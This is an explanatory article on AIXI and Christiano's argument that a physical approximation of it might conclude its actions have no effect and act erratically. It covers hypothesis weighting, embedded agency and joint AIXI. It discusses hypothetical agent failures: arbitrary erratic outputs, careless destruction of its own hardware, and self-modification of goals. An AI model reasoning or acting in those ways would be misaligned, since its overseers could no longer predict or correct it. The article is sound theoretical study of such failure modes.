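# AIXI and existential despair: how an idealized agent reasons about its own actions and its own destruction

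## What is AIXI, and why does it not see itself as part of the world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it as a standard for judging agents that do run, and to study precisely how a very capable agent would reason.

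In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 December 2011, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a physical approximation of AIXI would probably come to explain everything by physics alone, doubt that its decisions have any effect, and begin to behave erratically. Whether this is right depends on how AIXI forms and weighs its hypotheses, so it helps to describe the agent one part at a time.

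### The definition

The agent and its environment interact in cycles, numbered from 1 to a large final cycle *m*. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, such as moving a robot's limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent receives +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and 0 the rest of the time. The agent aims to maximize its total reward up to cycle *m*.

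Choosing the best action is hard for the agent because it does not know how its environment works. If it did, it could compute the outcome of every possible course of action and take the best. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, remarks that assuming this knowledge makes the whole problem trivial.

AIXI does not know how its environment works, so it considers every explanation that a computer could carry out. Each explanation is an environment program, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe a machine that receives the agent's actions on an input tape and writes a percept after each one. A percept may depend on the actions so far but not on later ones. One environment program might describe a chessboard and an opponent, and another a maze. A third might print the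 same percept forever, since the definition allows a program to ignore its input.

Before any evidence comes in, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. As percepts arrive, AIXI removes every program whose output, given the actions AIXI took, differs from the percepts it received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

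The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964 as part of a method for predicting sequences, without any actions. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by averaging the predictions of all programs that fit the data so far, using these weights. If a program generates the sequence, the method's errors have a guaranteed limit. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the method gave to the correct next symbol. The squares of these errors, added up over the whole infinite sequence, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. For a 100-bit program the total is at most 35, so the error must shrink towards zero. Program length depends on the choice of programming language, but switching languages changes every length by at most a constant. Theorists usually ignore this constant, though Genewein, Franklin and colleagues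 (2026) acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that it may matter in practice.

AIXI joins this way of learning to a search for the best action. In the 2012 survey Hutter writes the whole agent in one line, as a rule for the action in cycle *k*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

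It is easiest to read from right to left.

- *q* is an environment program, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is its weight.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *U*(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a*<sub>*m*</sub>) is the output of *q* when it receives the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub>.
- *o* and *r* are the observation and reward in each cycle. The equation under the last sum admits only programs whose output matches the listed percepts. For cycles before *k* these are the percepts that the agent really received, which is how programs that fail to fit drop out. From cycle *k* onwards they are one possible future.
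- The square bracket holds the total reward in that future.
- Each remaining sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" supposes that the agent then takes the best action open to it. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees each percept before it has to choose again.
- "arg max" picks out the action with the highest resulting score.

The formula does not divide by the total weight of the surviving programs. Doing so would scale every action's score equally and would not change the choice.

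### Two programs and two buttons

Suppose the agent has two buttons, left and right. So far it has only ever pressed left, and each press has brought a reward of 2. To keep the arithmetic small, let just two programs survive:

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of belief | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |

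A is two bits shorter than B, so it gets four times the weight, 0.8 to 0.2. With one cycle remaining, the expected reward is 2 for pressing left and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left.

With two cycles to go, the agent presses right. If B is true, the agent finds this out from the first reward and presses right again, for a total of 10. If A is true, it gets 1 and then presses left, for a total of 3. The average total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. If the agent presses left first, it learns nothing, since both programs predict the same reward, and its best average total is 4. AIXI therefore experiments when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by experimenting, and it needs no separate rule for curiosity.

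Suppose program A instead ignores the buttons and always gives a reward of 2. With one cycle to go, left still scores 2, while right scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6. Although the agent gives program A a weight of 0.8, A adds 1.6 to both scores, so the choice depends only on program B. If B predicted a reward of 0 for right, the agent would press left.

In both versions of the example, A and B predict every percept the agent has received equally well, but they make different predictions about what would happen if the agent pressed the button it has never pressed. Christiano's argument depends on the fact that two models with the same predictive record can lead to quite different actions if they predict different results for some other output. *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes this point as "just straightforward symbol pushing from the definition of AIXI".

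The convergence theorems do not rule out this problem. In the 2007 article, Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions approach the truth for the actions the agent takes, and notes that the actions are "pure spectators" in that proof. A history tests each program only along the path the agent followed. Hutter adds that the bounds on total loss for pure prediction have no counterpart for agents that act.

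### Outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses describe everything except AIXI itself. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts which percepts will follow a given string of actions, but not which actions AIXI will take. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states formally that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. The actions are conditions, supplied on an input tape by a source the program does not describe. AIXI compares two actions by writing each in turn onto that tape and checking the output, so it does not need to model what would cause it to take either one.

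A second reason is that every environment program is, by definition, something a computer can run, and AIXI is not. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, which Sterkenburg (2026) gives in a short form in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a computable predictor eventually learned every computable pattern of 0s and 1s. A program could then run the predictor at each step, find a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and write down that bit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than an even chance, so it fails to learn the pattern. Any predictor that does learn all computable patterns must therefore be uncomputable. AIXI contains such a predictor, so no environment program can include a working AIXI in the world it describes.

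Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although Hutter's 2012 survey had described it that way. An agent is limit-computable if some program could keep revising its guess at the agent's next action and eventually settle on the right one. This can fail for AIXI because two actions may tie for the best score, and no such program can reliably detect the tie. A version of AIXI that accepts a tiny shortfall from the best achievable reward is limit-computable, provided expected reward is defined in a suitable way.

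That proviso concerns semimeasures. An ordinary probability measure divides the whole probability of a history among its possible continuations, but a semimeasure may leave some of it unassigned. Formally, a semimeasure is a function ν on finite strings with ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(*x*) ≥ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> ν(*xa*), where *xa* is the string *x* followed by the symbol *a*. After some history, it might give the next symbol a 0.5 chance of being 0 and a 0.3 chance of being 1. The missing 0.2 is the chance that no next symbol ever comes. Such gaps are unavoidable in a set of hypotheses that contains all programs, because some programs stop producing output and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The definition of expected reward that causes the trouble for Leike and Hutter counts only histories that go on forever, so it excludes even the rewards that the agent collected before a history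 broke off. How to interpret the missing probability also matters for the anvil problem, the older worry that AIXI would carelessly destroy its own hardware.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain how AIXI differs from an agent in the real world. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He treats the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and he chooses what to press by comparing the function's outputs for different presses. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

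Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change, so which action she takes is one more fact about that environment. She will take only one action, and she has no function that takes the others as inputs and returns what would have happened. She is also smaller than her world and cannot hold an exact model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can alter or break the parts she thinks with.

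Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and it can change or destroy her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call "dualistic". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the same video-game comparison and call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. Hutter's 2012 survey describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but there the word means only that AIXI and the environment exchange signals. The survey leaves open whether AIXI has a model of itself that includes its own algorithm.

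Under its exact definition, AIXI cannot regard itself as part of its environment or allow for a second AIXI there. Hutter now accepts this too, and a paper he wrote with Genewein and colleagues lists both limits as shortcomings of the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's hypotheses with programs for whole universes, in which the agent's actions are among the things to predict.

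### Versions that a computer can run

An agent on a physical computer can at best approximate AIXI. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is named for its limits on computing time (*t*) and program length (*l*). It searches over programs that choose actions, whereas AIXI averages over programs that model the environment. Each candidate program is at most *l* bits long and must output an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl admits a candidate only if it finds a proof, of limited length, that the candidate never overestimates its future reward. In every cycle, it runs each admitted candidate for at most *t* steps and performs the action with the highest estimate.

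AIXItl takes on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> time per cycle. For candidate programs of only 100 bits, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, so AIXItl is impractical for anything but toy problems. A more practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data compression method with a tree search that had done well in computer Go. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

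Christiano's argument depends more on these systems being computable than on how fast they run. If a computer can run the agent, some program can describe a universe that contains that computer, including the signals on its output wire. Putnam's argument no longer excludes such a program from the agent's hypotheses, even if the agent could never run it in full. The program still has an input tape for the agent's actions, but it does not need to read the tape, because the physics it simulates already produces every signal the agent sends.

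## Why might AIXI conclude that its actions have no effect?

### The box and the two wires

Christiano imagines an agent, A, that runs some approximation of AIXI on a physical computer. The computer sits in an indestructible box with two wires through its wall. A receives all its perceptions, including rewards, on the input wire W1 and sends all its actions out on the output wire W2. The box prevents A from destroying itself, so any failure in this setup is separate from the anvil problem.

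The computer and the world outside obey the same physical laws. Christiano assumes that a short program can specify these laws and the universe's starting conditions, and that A can infer them. He supposes that adding another 10,000 bits to that program is enough to pick out the signals on the two wires. He thinks a more realistic agent, with only a rough model of its surroundings, would have the same problem, but the simple case is easier to treat formally.

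To begin with, he also pretends that A performs Solomonoff induction perfectly. Two environment programs are then the natural candidates:

- **Model 1.** A's outputs go onto W2, physics does the rest, and A receives the values on W1.
- **Model 2.** Physics does everything, A's outputs are ignored, and A receives the values on W1.

Both models predict every percept correctly. In Model 2, the simulated computer sends the same signals down W2 as the real one. Model 1 overwrites those signals with A's outputs, which are identical.

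A cannot settle the matter by experiment. Suppose it plans to move a robot arm right, then moves it left to test its own influence. The change of plan was a computation inside the box, so Model 2 predicts the leftward movement too. In Model 2, the computer's signals still reach the world, but the model ignores the input tape. The two models therefore disagree only about actions that A considers but the hardware does not produce. One commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* objected that the models cannot both be perfect predictors, because Model 2 would be true only if someone cut W2. But cutting W2 would stop the computer's signals from reaching the world, which contradicts Model 2.

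### How much shorter is Model 2?

Model 1 needs all the physics in Model 2, plus instructions for putting A's outputs on W2. If those instructions take 10,000 bits, Model 2 gets 2<sup>10,000</sup> times the weight of Model 1.

Several commenters doubted that Model 1 is so much more complex than Model 2. Model 2 treats the agent as ordinary matter and Model 1 makes an exception for it, but one commenter had this reversed and thought Model 1 should be simpler because Model 2 leaves an agent-shaped hole in the universe where different laws apply. A better objection was that Model 2 also has to locate W1, so the only extra bits Model 1 needs are those for finding and controlling W2 once W1 has been found. Christiano agreed that this takes substantially fewer than the full 10,000 bits but thought the difference was still large enough. Even a 300-bit difference would make Model 2 outweigh Model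 1 by about 10<sup>90</sup> to 1. He told another critic that he had "smuggled in by hypothesis" the figure of 10,000. The exact figure matters little, provided the difference is much larger than the number of bits needed for a small change to Model 2.

A different commenter proposed a world in which a repeater station copies A's outputs straight back to it. "It repeats what I send" is surely a shorter program than one that ignores A's outputs and generates the same complicated sequence some other way. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe generates A's outputs without any additional assumption, since A is in the universe. That explains why Model 2 needs no separate list of them. But if A perceived nothing except echoes, a copying program would still be far shorter than one that describes a universe and finds two wires in it. The argument therefore needs percepts rich enough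 to make physics the best explanation of them, and Christiano's setup assumes this. (A later critic pressed a related point, that AIXI takes its actions as free inputs and has no need to explain them.)

### From Model 2 to Model 3

Believing Model 2 would not make AIXI give up and do nothing. Model 2 adds the same amount to every action's score, so it doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses, however much weight it has. The same was true of the program that ignored the buttons in the earlier example. Christiano accepts this, and considers whether A might then act as if Model 1 were true and "behave appropriately for a surprising reason".

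He thinks this unlikely, because many programs are longer than Model 2 but much shorter than Model 1, and some of them respond to A's outputs. Model 3, an example he calls intentionally silly, is the same as Model 2 except that if A ever outputs the sequence 0011011000111010100, a large reward arrives on the next step. A has never output that sequence, so Model 3 fits the history as well as the other two.

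Model 3 has to store the 19-bit sequence, watch for it and alter the reward. Suppose for illustration that this takes 200 bits.

| Model | Bits more than Model 2 | Weight relative to Model 1 | What A's outputs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0 | 2<sup>10,000</sup> | Nothing |
| Model 3 | 200 | 2<sup>9,800</sup> | One sequence brings a large reward |
| Model 1 | 10,000 | 1 | They go onto W2 and affect the world |

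Model 3 has about 10<sup>2,950</sup> times the weight of Model 1. A larger difference in reward under Model 1 could in principle make up for this. But if the reward in each cycle lies between 0 and 1, that difference can be at most one point per remaining cycle. If outputting the sequence earns one additional point under Model 3, Model 1 could outweigh it only if more than 10<sup>2,950</sup> cycles remained. With fewer cycles, and only these three models to consider, A outputs the sequence.

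When no reward comes, A eliminates Model 3 and then has reason to try Model 4, which is the same program with a different sequence. Christiano adds that A would not literally work through a list like this, since other models would influence its behaviour differently, but the example illustrates the kind of failure he expects.

Testing does not solve this problem, because there are far too many sequences to try. Each bit that A outputs completes exactly one sequence of any given length, so after *T* bits A has tried at most *T* sequences of that length. An agent that sent a billion bits a second for thirty years would have tried fewer than 10<sup>18</sup>, leaving more than half of all 61-bit sequences untested. A model built on one of those needs about 42 bits more than Model 3, so it still outweighs Model 1 by roughly 2<sup>9,758</sup>. A also does not learn from failed models that such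 models are generally false. When one fails, the surviving programs keep their relative weights, so Model 1 gains no weight relative to the untested models.

### Could the strange models cancel out?

One commenter asked why Model 2's probability should matter if Model 2 has no effect, and suggested allowing AIXI only hypotheses that respond to its outputs. This would remove Model 2 but leave every variant of Model 3, with the same advantage over Model 1 as before. Model 2 does drop out of the decision, as Christiano himself says, but showing that the variants of Model 3 also drop out would take a separate argument.

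Another commenter argued that such models should cancel out. Suppose Model 3.1 adds some amount to A's reward after a certain output, and Model 3.2 subtracts the same amount. The two programs seem equally complex, and if A has never produced the output, they fit the history equally well, so they should have equal weight and cancel. AIXI considers every program, so each one that adds a strange reward should have a counterpart that subtracts it, and the whole family should have as little influence as Model 2.

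People have made the same argument about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a threat is so large that it dominates a decision despite its tiny probability. A forum comment entitled *The whole point is that you can describe 3^^^^3 pretty simply* (the symbols denote a number far too large to write out) compares two pieces of code. One wipes an enormous data structure if an AI saves a child, and the other wipes it if the AI does not. The commenter considers them equally complicated and concludes that the AI should weigh them equally.

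For AIXI, "equally complicated" has to mean almost exactly equal in weight. Suppose Models 3.1 and 3.2 each have about 2<sup>9,800</sup> times the weight of Model 1, and all three concern rewards of similar size. Model 1 determines the action only if the weights of the other two differ by less than one part in 2<sup>9,800</sup>. If one of their programs is a single bit longer than the other, it has half the weight, and the half that doesn't cancel is still about 2<sup>9,799</sup> times the weight of Model 1.

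Infinitely many programs give a reward after a particular output, and infinitely many give a penalty. AIXI adds up the weights in each group, and for the groups to cancel, the two totals would have to agree in roughly their first 9,800 binary digits. A programming language might guarantee this if every program for a reward had a counterpart of exactly the same length for a penalty, but ordinary languages have no such symmetry. The symmetry would also have to exclude Model 1. A program can follow Model 1 up to the present and then invert all the rewards, and if that program were as short as Model 1, the two would cancel as well.

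The limits on reward cause another mismatch. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and A usually gets 0.1, a model can predict that the output will gain A as much as 0.9 in one cycle, but can predict a loss of at most 0.1. A would then have a reason to try the output even if the twins had exactly equal weight.

Results about how AIXI depends on its programming language do little to support the cancellation argument. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), another paper by Leike and Hutter, points out that a theorem limits the effect of a change of language on Solomonoff induction, but no such theorem is known for AIXI. It describes unlucky or malicious choices of language that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better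 in some. So if one policy beats another in some environment, it loses to that policy in a different one. The commenter was therefore right that opposing hypotheses exist, but AIXI's choice depends on how they are weighted, and the theorem does not show that they have equal weight.

Christiano anticipated the cancellation argument in his post, where he compares the problem to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that one should bet on God because the possible gain is infinite. A common reply is that some other god might punish exactly those who make the bet, so the two possibilities cancel. Christiano grants that the strange models might likewise "add up to normality", but finds this "outlandishly unlikely". He offers no calculation, but the ones above support him, at least if the gap between Models 1 and 2 is anywhere near as large as he assumes. The comparison is imperfect because Model 3 doesn't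 need the huge gain that makes a far-fetched hypothesis win in the Wager. It can win with a modest gain, since Model 1 has so little weight.

We can't predict from this what A would do, because that depends on which of the strange models have the most weight after they partly cancel out, and nobody can compute this. Christiano claims only that the result would be arbitrary.

### If Model 1 did win

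If A somehow settled on Model 1, Christiano thinks it would face the older problem. It would believe that the values on W2 magically match its outputs, and would see no reason to protect the computer that actually produces them. Splitting its belief between Models 1 and 2 would not make it more careful, because A doesn't care what it does in the worlds where Model 2 is true.

Model 1 also gives A a poor understanding of its own later decisions. A comment on *Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post from November 2012, applies Christiano's argument to an agent that can rewrite its own goals. The commenter expects the agent to have trouble seeing how the rewrite would affect its later actions. The futures with and without the rewrite would look similar to the agent, apart from what appears on a screen.

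A commenter made a more hopeful suggestion, describing a program, B, that contains both the world's program and A's own. Given a possible output, B assumes as a matter of logic that A's program produces it, then infers what the world would send back. B predicts the real history correctly and, unlike Model 2, responds to A's outputs. An agent that relied on B would follow updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as though it were deciding what its algorithm does everywhere it runs. The commenter thought that suitable rewards might train A to reason this way. Christiano replied that training might get A to imitate such an agent but did not seem able to make A believe B. The weighting rule gives his doubt some support, because B fits the same percepts as Models 1 and 3, and rewards that all three predict cannot raise B's weight relative to the other two.

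### Agents with limited computing power

Christiano has so far treated A as a perfect reasoner. He then drops this assumption and asks whether a real approximation might avoid the problem because it fails to notice that Model 2 is true.

Some commenters thought A's attempt to use Model 2 would have to fail. Suppose A considers a world that contains A and asks what would follow if its next output were 0. To find out, it runs the world's program, which simulates A. The simulated A is considering the same question, so it starts its own simulation, and this repeats without end. If they are right, no computable version of AIXI could ever use Model 2. Another commenter added that a computer inside a universe usually lacks the memory to simulate that universe up to the present.

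Christiano replied to such objections that he cannot simulate himself either, yet he can believe that human behaviour results from physical law and make predictions on that basis. He was less sure whether AIXI could do the same, and admitted that he might hold such beliefs only because he is more introspective than AIXI.

How far this answers the regress depends on the approximation. In each cycle, AIXItl computes for far longer than it lets any one candidate program run, so no candidate can simulate a world with AIXItl in it. The regress is therefore a real obstacle for an agent that tests hypotheses only by running them. But people accept physics without running it in full, and the regress would no longer protect an approximation that could do the same from concluding that its actions have no effect.

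Christiano suggests that A might stay with Model 1 because it is easier to check than Model 2. A can easily confirm that Model 1 gives the right value on W2 at almost every step, because Model 1 copies A's output. Checking Model 2 means simulating the computer, and A has time to do that for only a few bits. A might also assign zero probability to the two models always agreeing, since Model 1 depends on an input that A regards as undetermined. Every observed agreement would then look like a coincidence. If A treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses half its weight for each one. Once Model 2 has about 10,000 more unchecked bits than Model 1, it has lost its entire advantage.

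Christiano considers it very fragile to rely on an AI behaving well because it has failed to realize something, and he gives three reasons why A would probably come to accept Model 2 anyway.

The same mistake would affect other theories too. An agent that halves a theory's weight for every result it has not computed will eventually reject any theory that takes too much computation to run in full, including correct theories of weather or computer chips. A sensible agent would instead assign some fixed probability to the theory being exactly right. If that probability were 1 percent, Model 2 would lose about 7 bits once and keep nearly all of its 10,000-bit lead.

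A might also be able to observe its own hardware. Suppose a camera shows it a transistor whose state determines the next value on W2. Model 1 replaces the value on the wire but uses ordinary physics for the transistor, so it must predict the transistor just as Model 2 does. If Model 2 predicts the transistor correctly, it also predicts the wire correctly. Model 1 therefore has an advantage only when A sees the wire but none of the events that led to its value, which may be rare. Christiano notes that more complicated models, in which A's outputs affect the world more subtly, might do better than Model 1 here.

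Finally, the part of A that makes inferences might use the fact that an algorithm produces A's outputs, if only to save computing time. It would then assign a positive probability to the possibility that the two models are equivalent, and the evidence would eventually lead it to Model 2.

The argument about hardware is the most concrete of these, but it applies only to an agent with the right sensors, and Christiano says that a full answer would need much more detail about A's observations and its method of inference. Accepting Model 2 is also not enough to make an agent behave erratically. A limited agent might find Models 1 and 2 but no variant like Model 3, in which case only Model 1 would affect its choice of action. For a real approximation to fail in the way Christiano describes, it must search well enough to find physics and widely enough to give serious weight to arbitrary exceptions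 to physics.

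## Does the argument hold for AIXI as defined, and for agents that predict their own actions?

### Are the agent's actions free?

In January 2025 Cole Wyeth, who has worked on the theory of AIXI with Hutter, objected that AIXI does not reason as Christiano described. Every environment program receives the agent's actions on its input tape, at no cost in program length. Suppose AIXI sees a robot arm make exactly the movements in its own record of past choices. A program that copies the movements from the tape explains them perfectly, and Wyeth considered this strictly simpler than any explanation through the physics of a computer. AIXI would then have no reason to prefer Model 2. (He also expected the strange models to cancel out, as an earlier commenter had.)

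The models don't need any bits to encode the actions, but Christiano's comparison already accounts for that. Model 1's additional 10,000 bits specify only where and when to put the actions into the simulated universe.

As with the repeater station, copying is the simpler explanation only if AIXI has nothing else to explain. Once a program contains the physics needed for AIXI's other percepts, that physics already produces the arm's movements, and copying them from the tape would require extra code.

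Receiving the actions as input therefore helps Model 1 only if the physics in Model 2 predicts the agent's actions imperfectly. Model 1 reads each action from the tape, so it can't get the action wrong. Model 2 has to predict whatever the percepts reveal about the actions, and its weight falls each time it gives the true outcome a probability below 1.

### How quickly does Model 2 lose its lead?

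A single deterministic program is ruled out by its first wrong prediction, so let Model 2 now stand for a family of physics-only programs that together assign probabilities. Suppose that A's percepts reveal every action, that A can't observe its own hardware, and that Model 2 gives probability *p* to each action A takes. Each action then multiplies Model 2's weight relative to Model 1 by *p*, a loss of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits.

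| Probability Model 2 gives to each action taken | Bits lost per action | Actions until a 10,000-bit lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | about 66,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | about 690,000 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0000014 | about 6.9 billion |
| 1 | 0 | never |

At one action per second, 690,000 actions take eight days and 6.9 billion take about 220 years. A 300-bit lead would last only about 20,700 actions at a probability of 0.99. If the percepts reveal one action in a hundred, all these figures grow a hundredfold.

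Model 3 and its relatives contain the same physics as Model 2, so they make the same errors and lose weight at the same rate. Once Model 1 is ahead, the simplest model that predicts well and includes a strange exception is Model 1 with the exception added. If the exception takes 200 bits, that model has 2<sup>−200</sup> times the weight of plain Model 1, too little to affect the agent's choices in ordinary circumstances. Imperfect prediction would therefore end both the erratic behaviour and the despair, although A might behave erratically for a long time first.

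Christiano's own example is in the last row of the table. His Model 2 predicts every action with certainty, so no amount of experience reduces its lead.

No environment program can contain a working AIXI as Hutter defined it, so simulating physics is not a general way to compute AIXI's actions. A program might still predict them well, for example if AIXI always presses the left button, but nothing guarantees that it will predict every action correctly. Wyeth's objection therefore has some force for the ideal agent, which nobody can build, but much less for a deterministic program on a digital computer, which is the kind of agent Christiano's argument is about.

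Wyeth has made a related claim about a variant of AIXI that recalculates its own past choices. It would be hard to predict those choices with certainty from physics, but the agent computes them exactly. He concludes that the agent will believe it has free will exactly when its choices control its actions. The table supports this conclusion as long as the predictions from physics are imperfect. If they are perfect, the computer's choices still control the arm, but the agent never comes to believe that they do.

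### An agent without an input tape

A more radical response is to remove the input tape. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts as one sequence (first action, first percept, second action, and so on). Every hypothesis must then predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as Model 2 does, and none takes actions as input from outside.

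An agent that predicts its own actions might not despair, even though its hypotheses describe what happens and have no input for a different action. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for predictive models in general, between an environment model, which predicts observations given actions, and a joint model, which has no outside input and describes the combined process as it actually unfolds. To choose an action, an agent with a joint model needs a rule for extracting a prediction about each action it might take.

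Joint AIXI does this by conditioning. It supposes that it has taken an action, updates its beliefs as if it had observed the action, and then predicts the percept. If λ is a hypothesis, *h* the history so far and *a* the action under consideration, the update is

$$w(\lambda \mid h,a)=w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here *w* is the agent's belief in the hypothesis, λ(*a* | *h*) is the probability of the action under the hypothesis, and ρ(*a* | *h*) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight if its probability for the action is above this average and loses weight if it is below.

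Suppose an agent has one decision left and two physics-only hypotheses, each with probability 0.5. Under the first, it takes action *a* and gets a reward of 1. Under the second, it takes action *b* and gets a reward of 0. Ordinary AIXI would treat these hypotheses as environment programs that ignore the agent's action, so the reward would be 1 under the first and 0 under the second whatever the agent does. Both actions would then have an expected reward of 0.5, and AIXI would be indifferent between them.

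Joint AIXI takes *a*, even though its choice changes nothing under either hypothesis. If it supposes that it takes *a*, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, and the expected reward is 1. If it supposes that it takes *b*, the second hypothesis becomes certain and the expected reward is 0. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents reason in the same way, observe that such agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in.

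### The price of treating actions as evidence

Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one that indicates the best expected outcome. Its main rival, causal decision theory, treats the choice as an intervention from outside and recommends the action with the best effects. In the example, the choice does not affect which hypothesis is true, so a causal reasoner has no reason to prefer *a*.

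Evidential reasoning can go wrong when an action is a symptom of something bad but not a cause of it. For example, a fault in the power supply might make the agent likely to press *b* and also lower its reward. Pressing *a* wouldn't repair the fault, but if the agent can't otherwise tell whether the fault is present, pressing *a* is evidence that it is absent. An evidential agent may therefore press *a* even if pressing *b* has a real advantage.

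The same habit can help an agent that deals with copies of itself. Meulemans and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two identical AI agents. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other agent does. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, expecting 2 points rather than the 1 it would get by defecting.

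They also argue that causal reasoning is no longer justified once the agent is part of the universe it models. An embedded agent's deliberation is one more process inside that universe, and nothing intervenes from outside. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary AIXI models its own choices correctly. But the power-supply case can arise for an embedded agent too, so the argument doesn't remove the problem.

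Wyeth and Hutter mention a compromise agent that converts each joint hypothesis into an environment that responds to actions before averaging over the environments. It judges hypotheses by how well they predict percepts given the actions, so an action is no longer evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it. This restores causal learning, and with it the indifference that joint AIXI avoided.

### Does joint AIXI learn how its world works?

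A preference between actions is useful only if the agent's predictions are accurate, and joint AIXI's predictions might not be. The usual guarantees for Solomonoff induction assume that the data come from one of the hypotheses. Joint AIXI's percepts may meet this assumption, but its actions come from a planning process that is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

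They begin with a world that returns each bit the agent outputs as its reward. Building on a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of copies shrinks to zero.

Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way because one of its environment programs copies the input and keeps its weight whatever the actions are. The two agents' beliefs therefore differ by more than a constant factor, so theorems about one don't automatically apply to the other.

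Normalizing the predictor removes the failure. Solomonoff's distribution is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalizing rescales them to add up to exactly 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, after normalization, the agent's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic world its hypotheses cover, as long as the percepts never stop. This holds even if an adversary picks the actions.

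Together, the two results explain the failure in the copying world. After normalization, the wrong bit's probability approaches zero, so its probability under the original predictor must approach zero too. Nearly all the probability that the original predictor does not assign to the correct bit must therefore be the missing probability, which represents the chance that the sequence ends.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds, which is the most practical question. These theorems don't settle it because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the adversarial sequence. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to worlds with randomness, and the result does not establish how fast the agent learns. Like the convergence theorems for AIXI, it covers only the actions the agent takes, whereas Christiano's argument concerns the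 actions it doesn't take.

### Hypotheses that can contain the agent

The adversary would be unnecessary if the agent's own behaviour were among its hypotheses. This condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy. Adding a hypothesis that describes the agent changes the agent's predictions, which changes its behaviour, so the hypothesis no longer describes it.

Reflective oracles solve this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to settle itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. A program could ask that question about itself and then output the opposite of the answer, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random. If it flips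 a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist.

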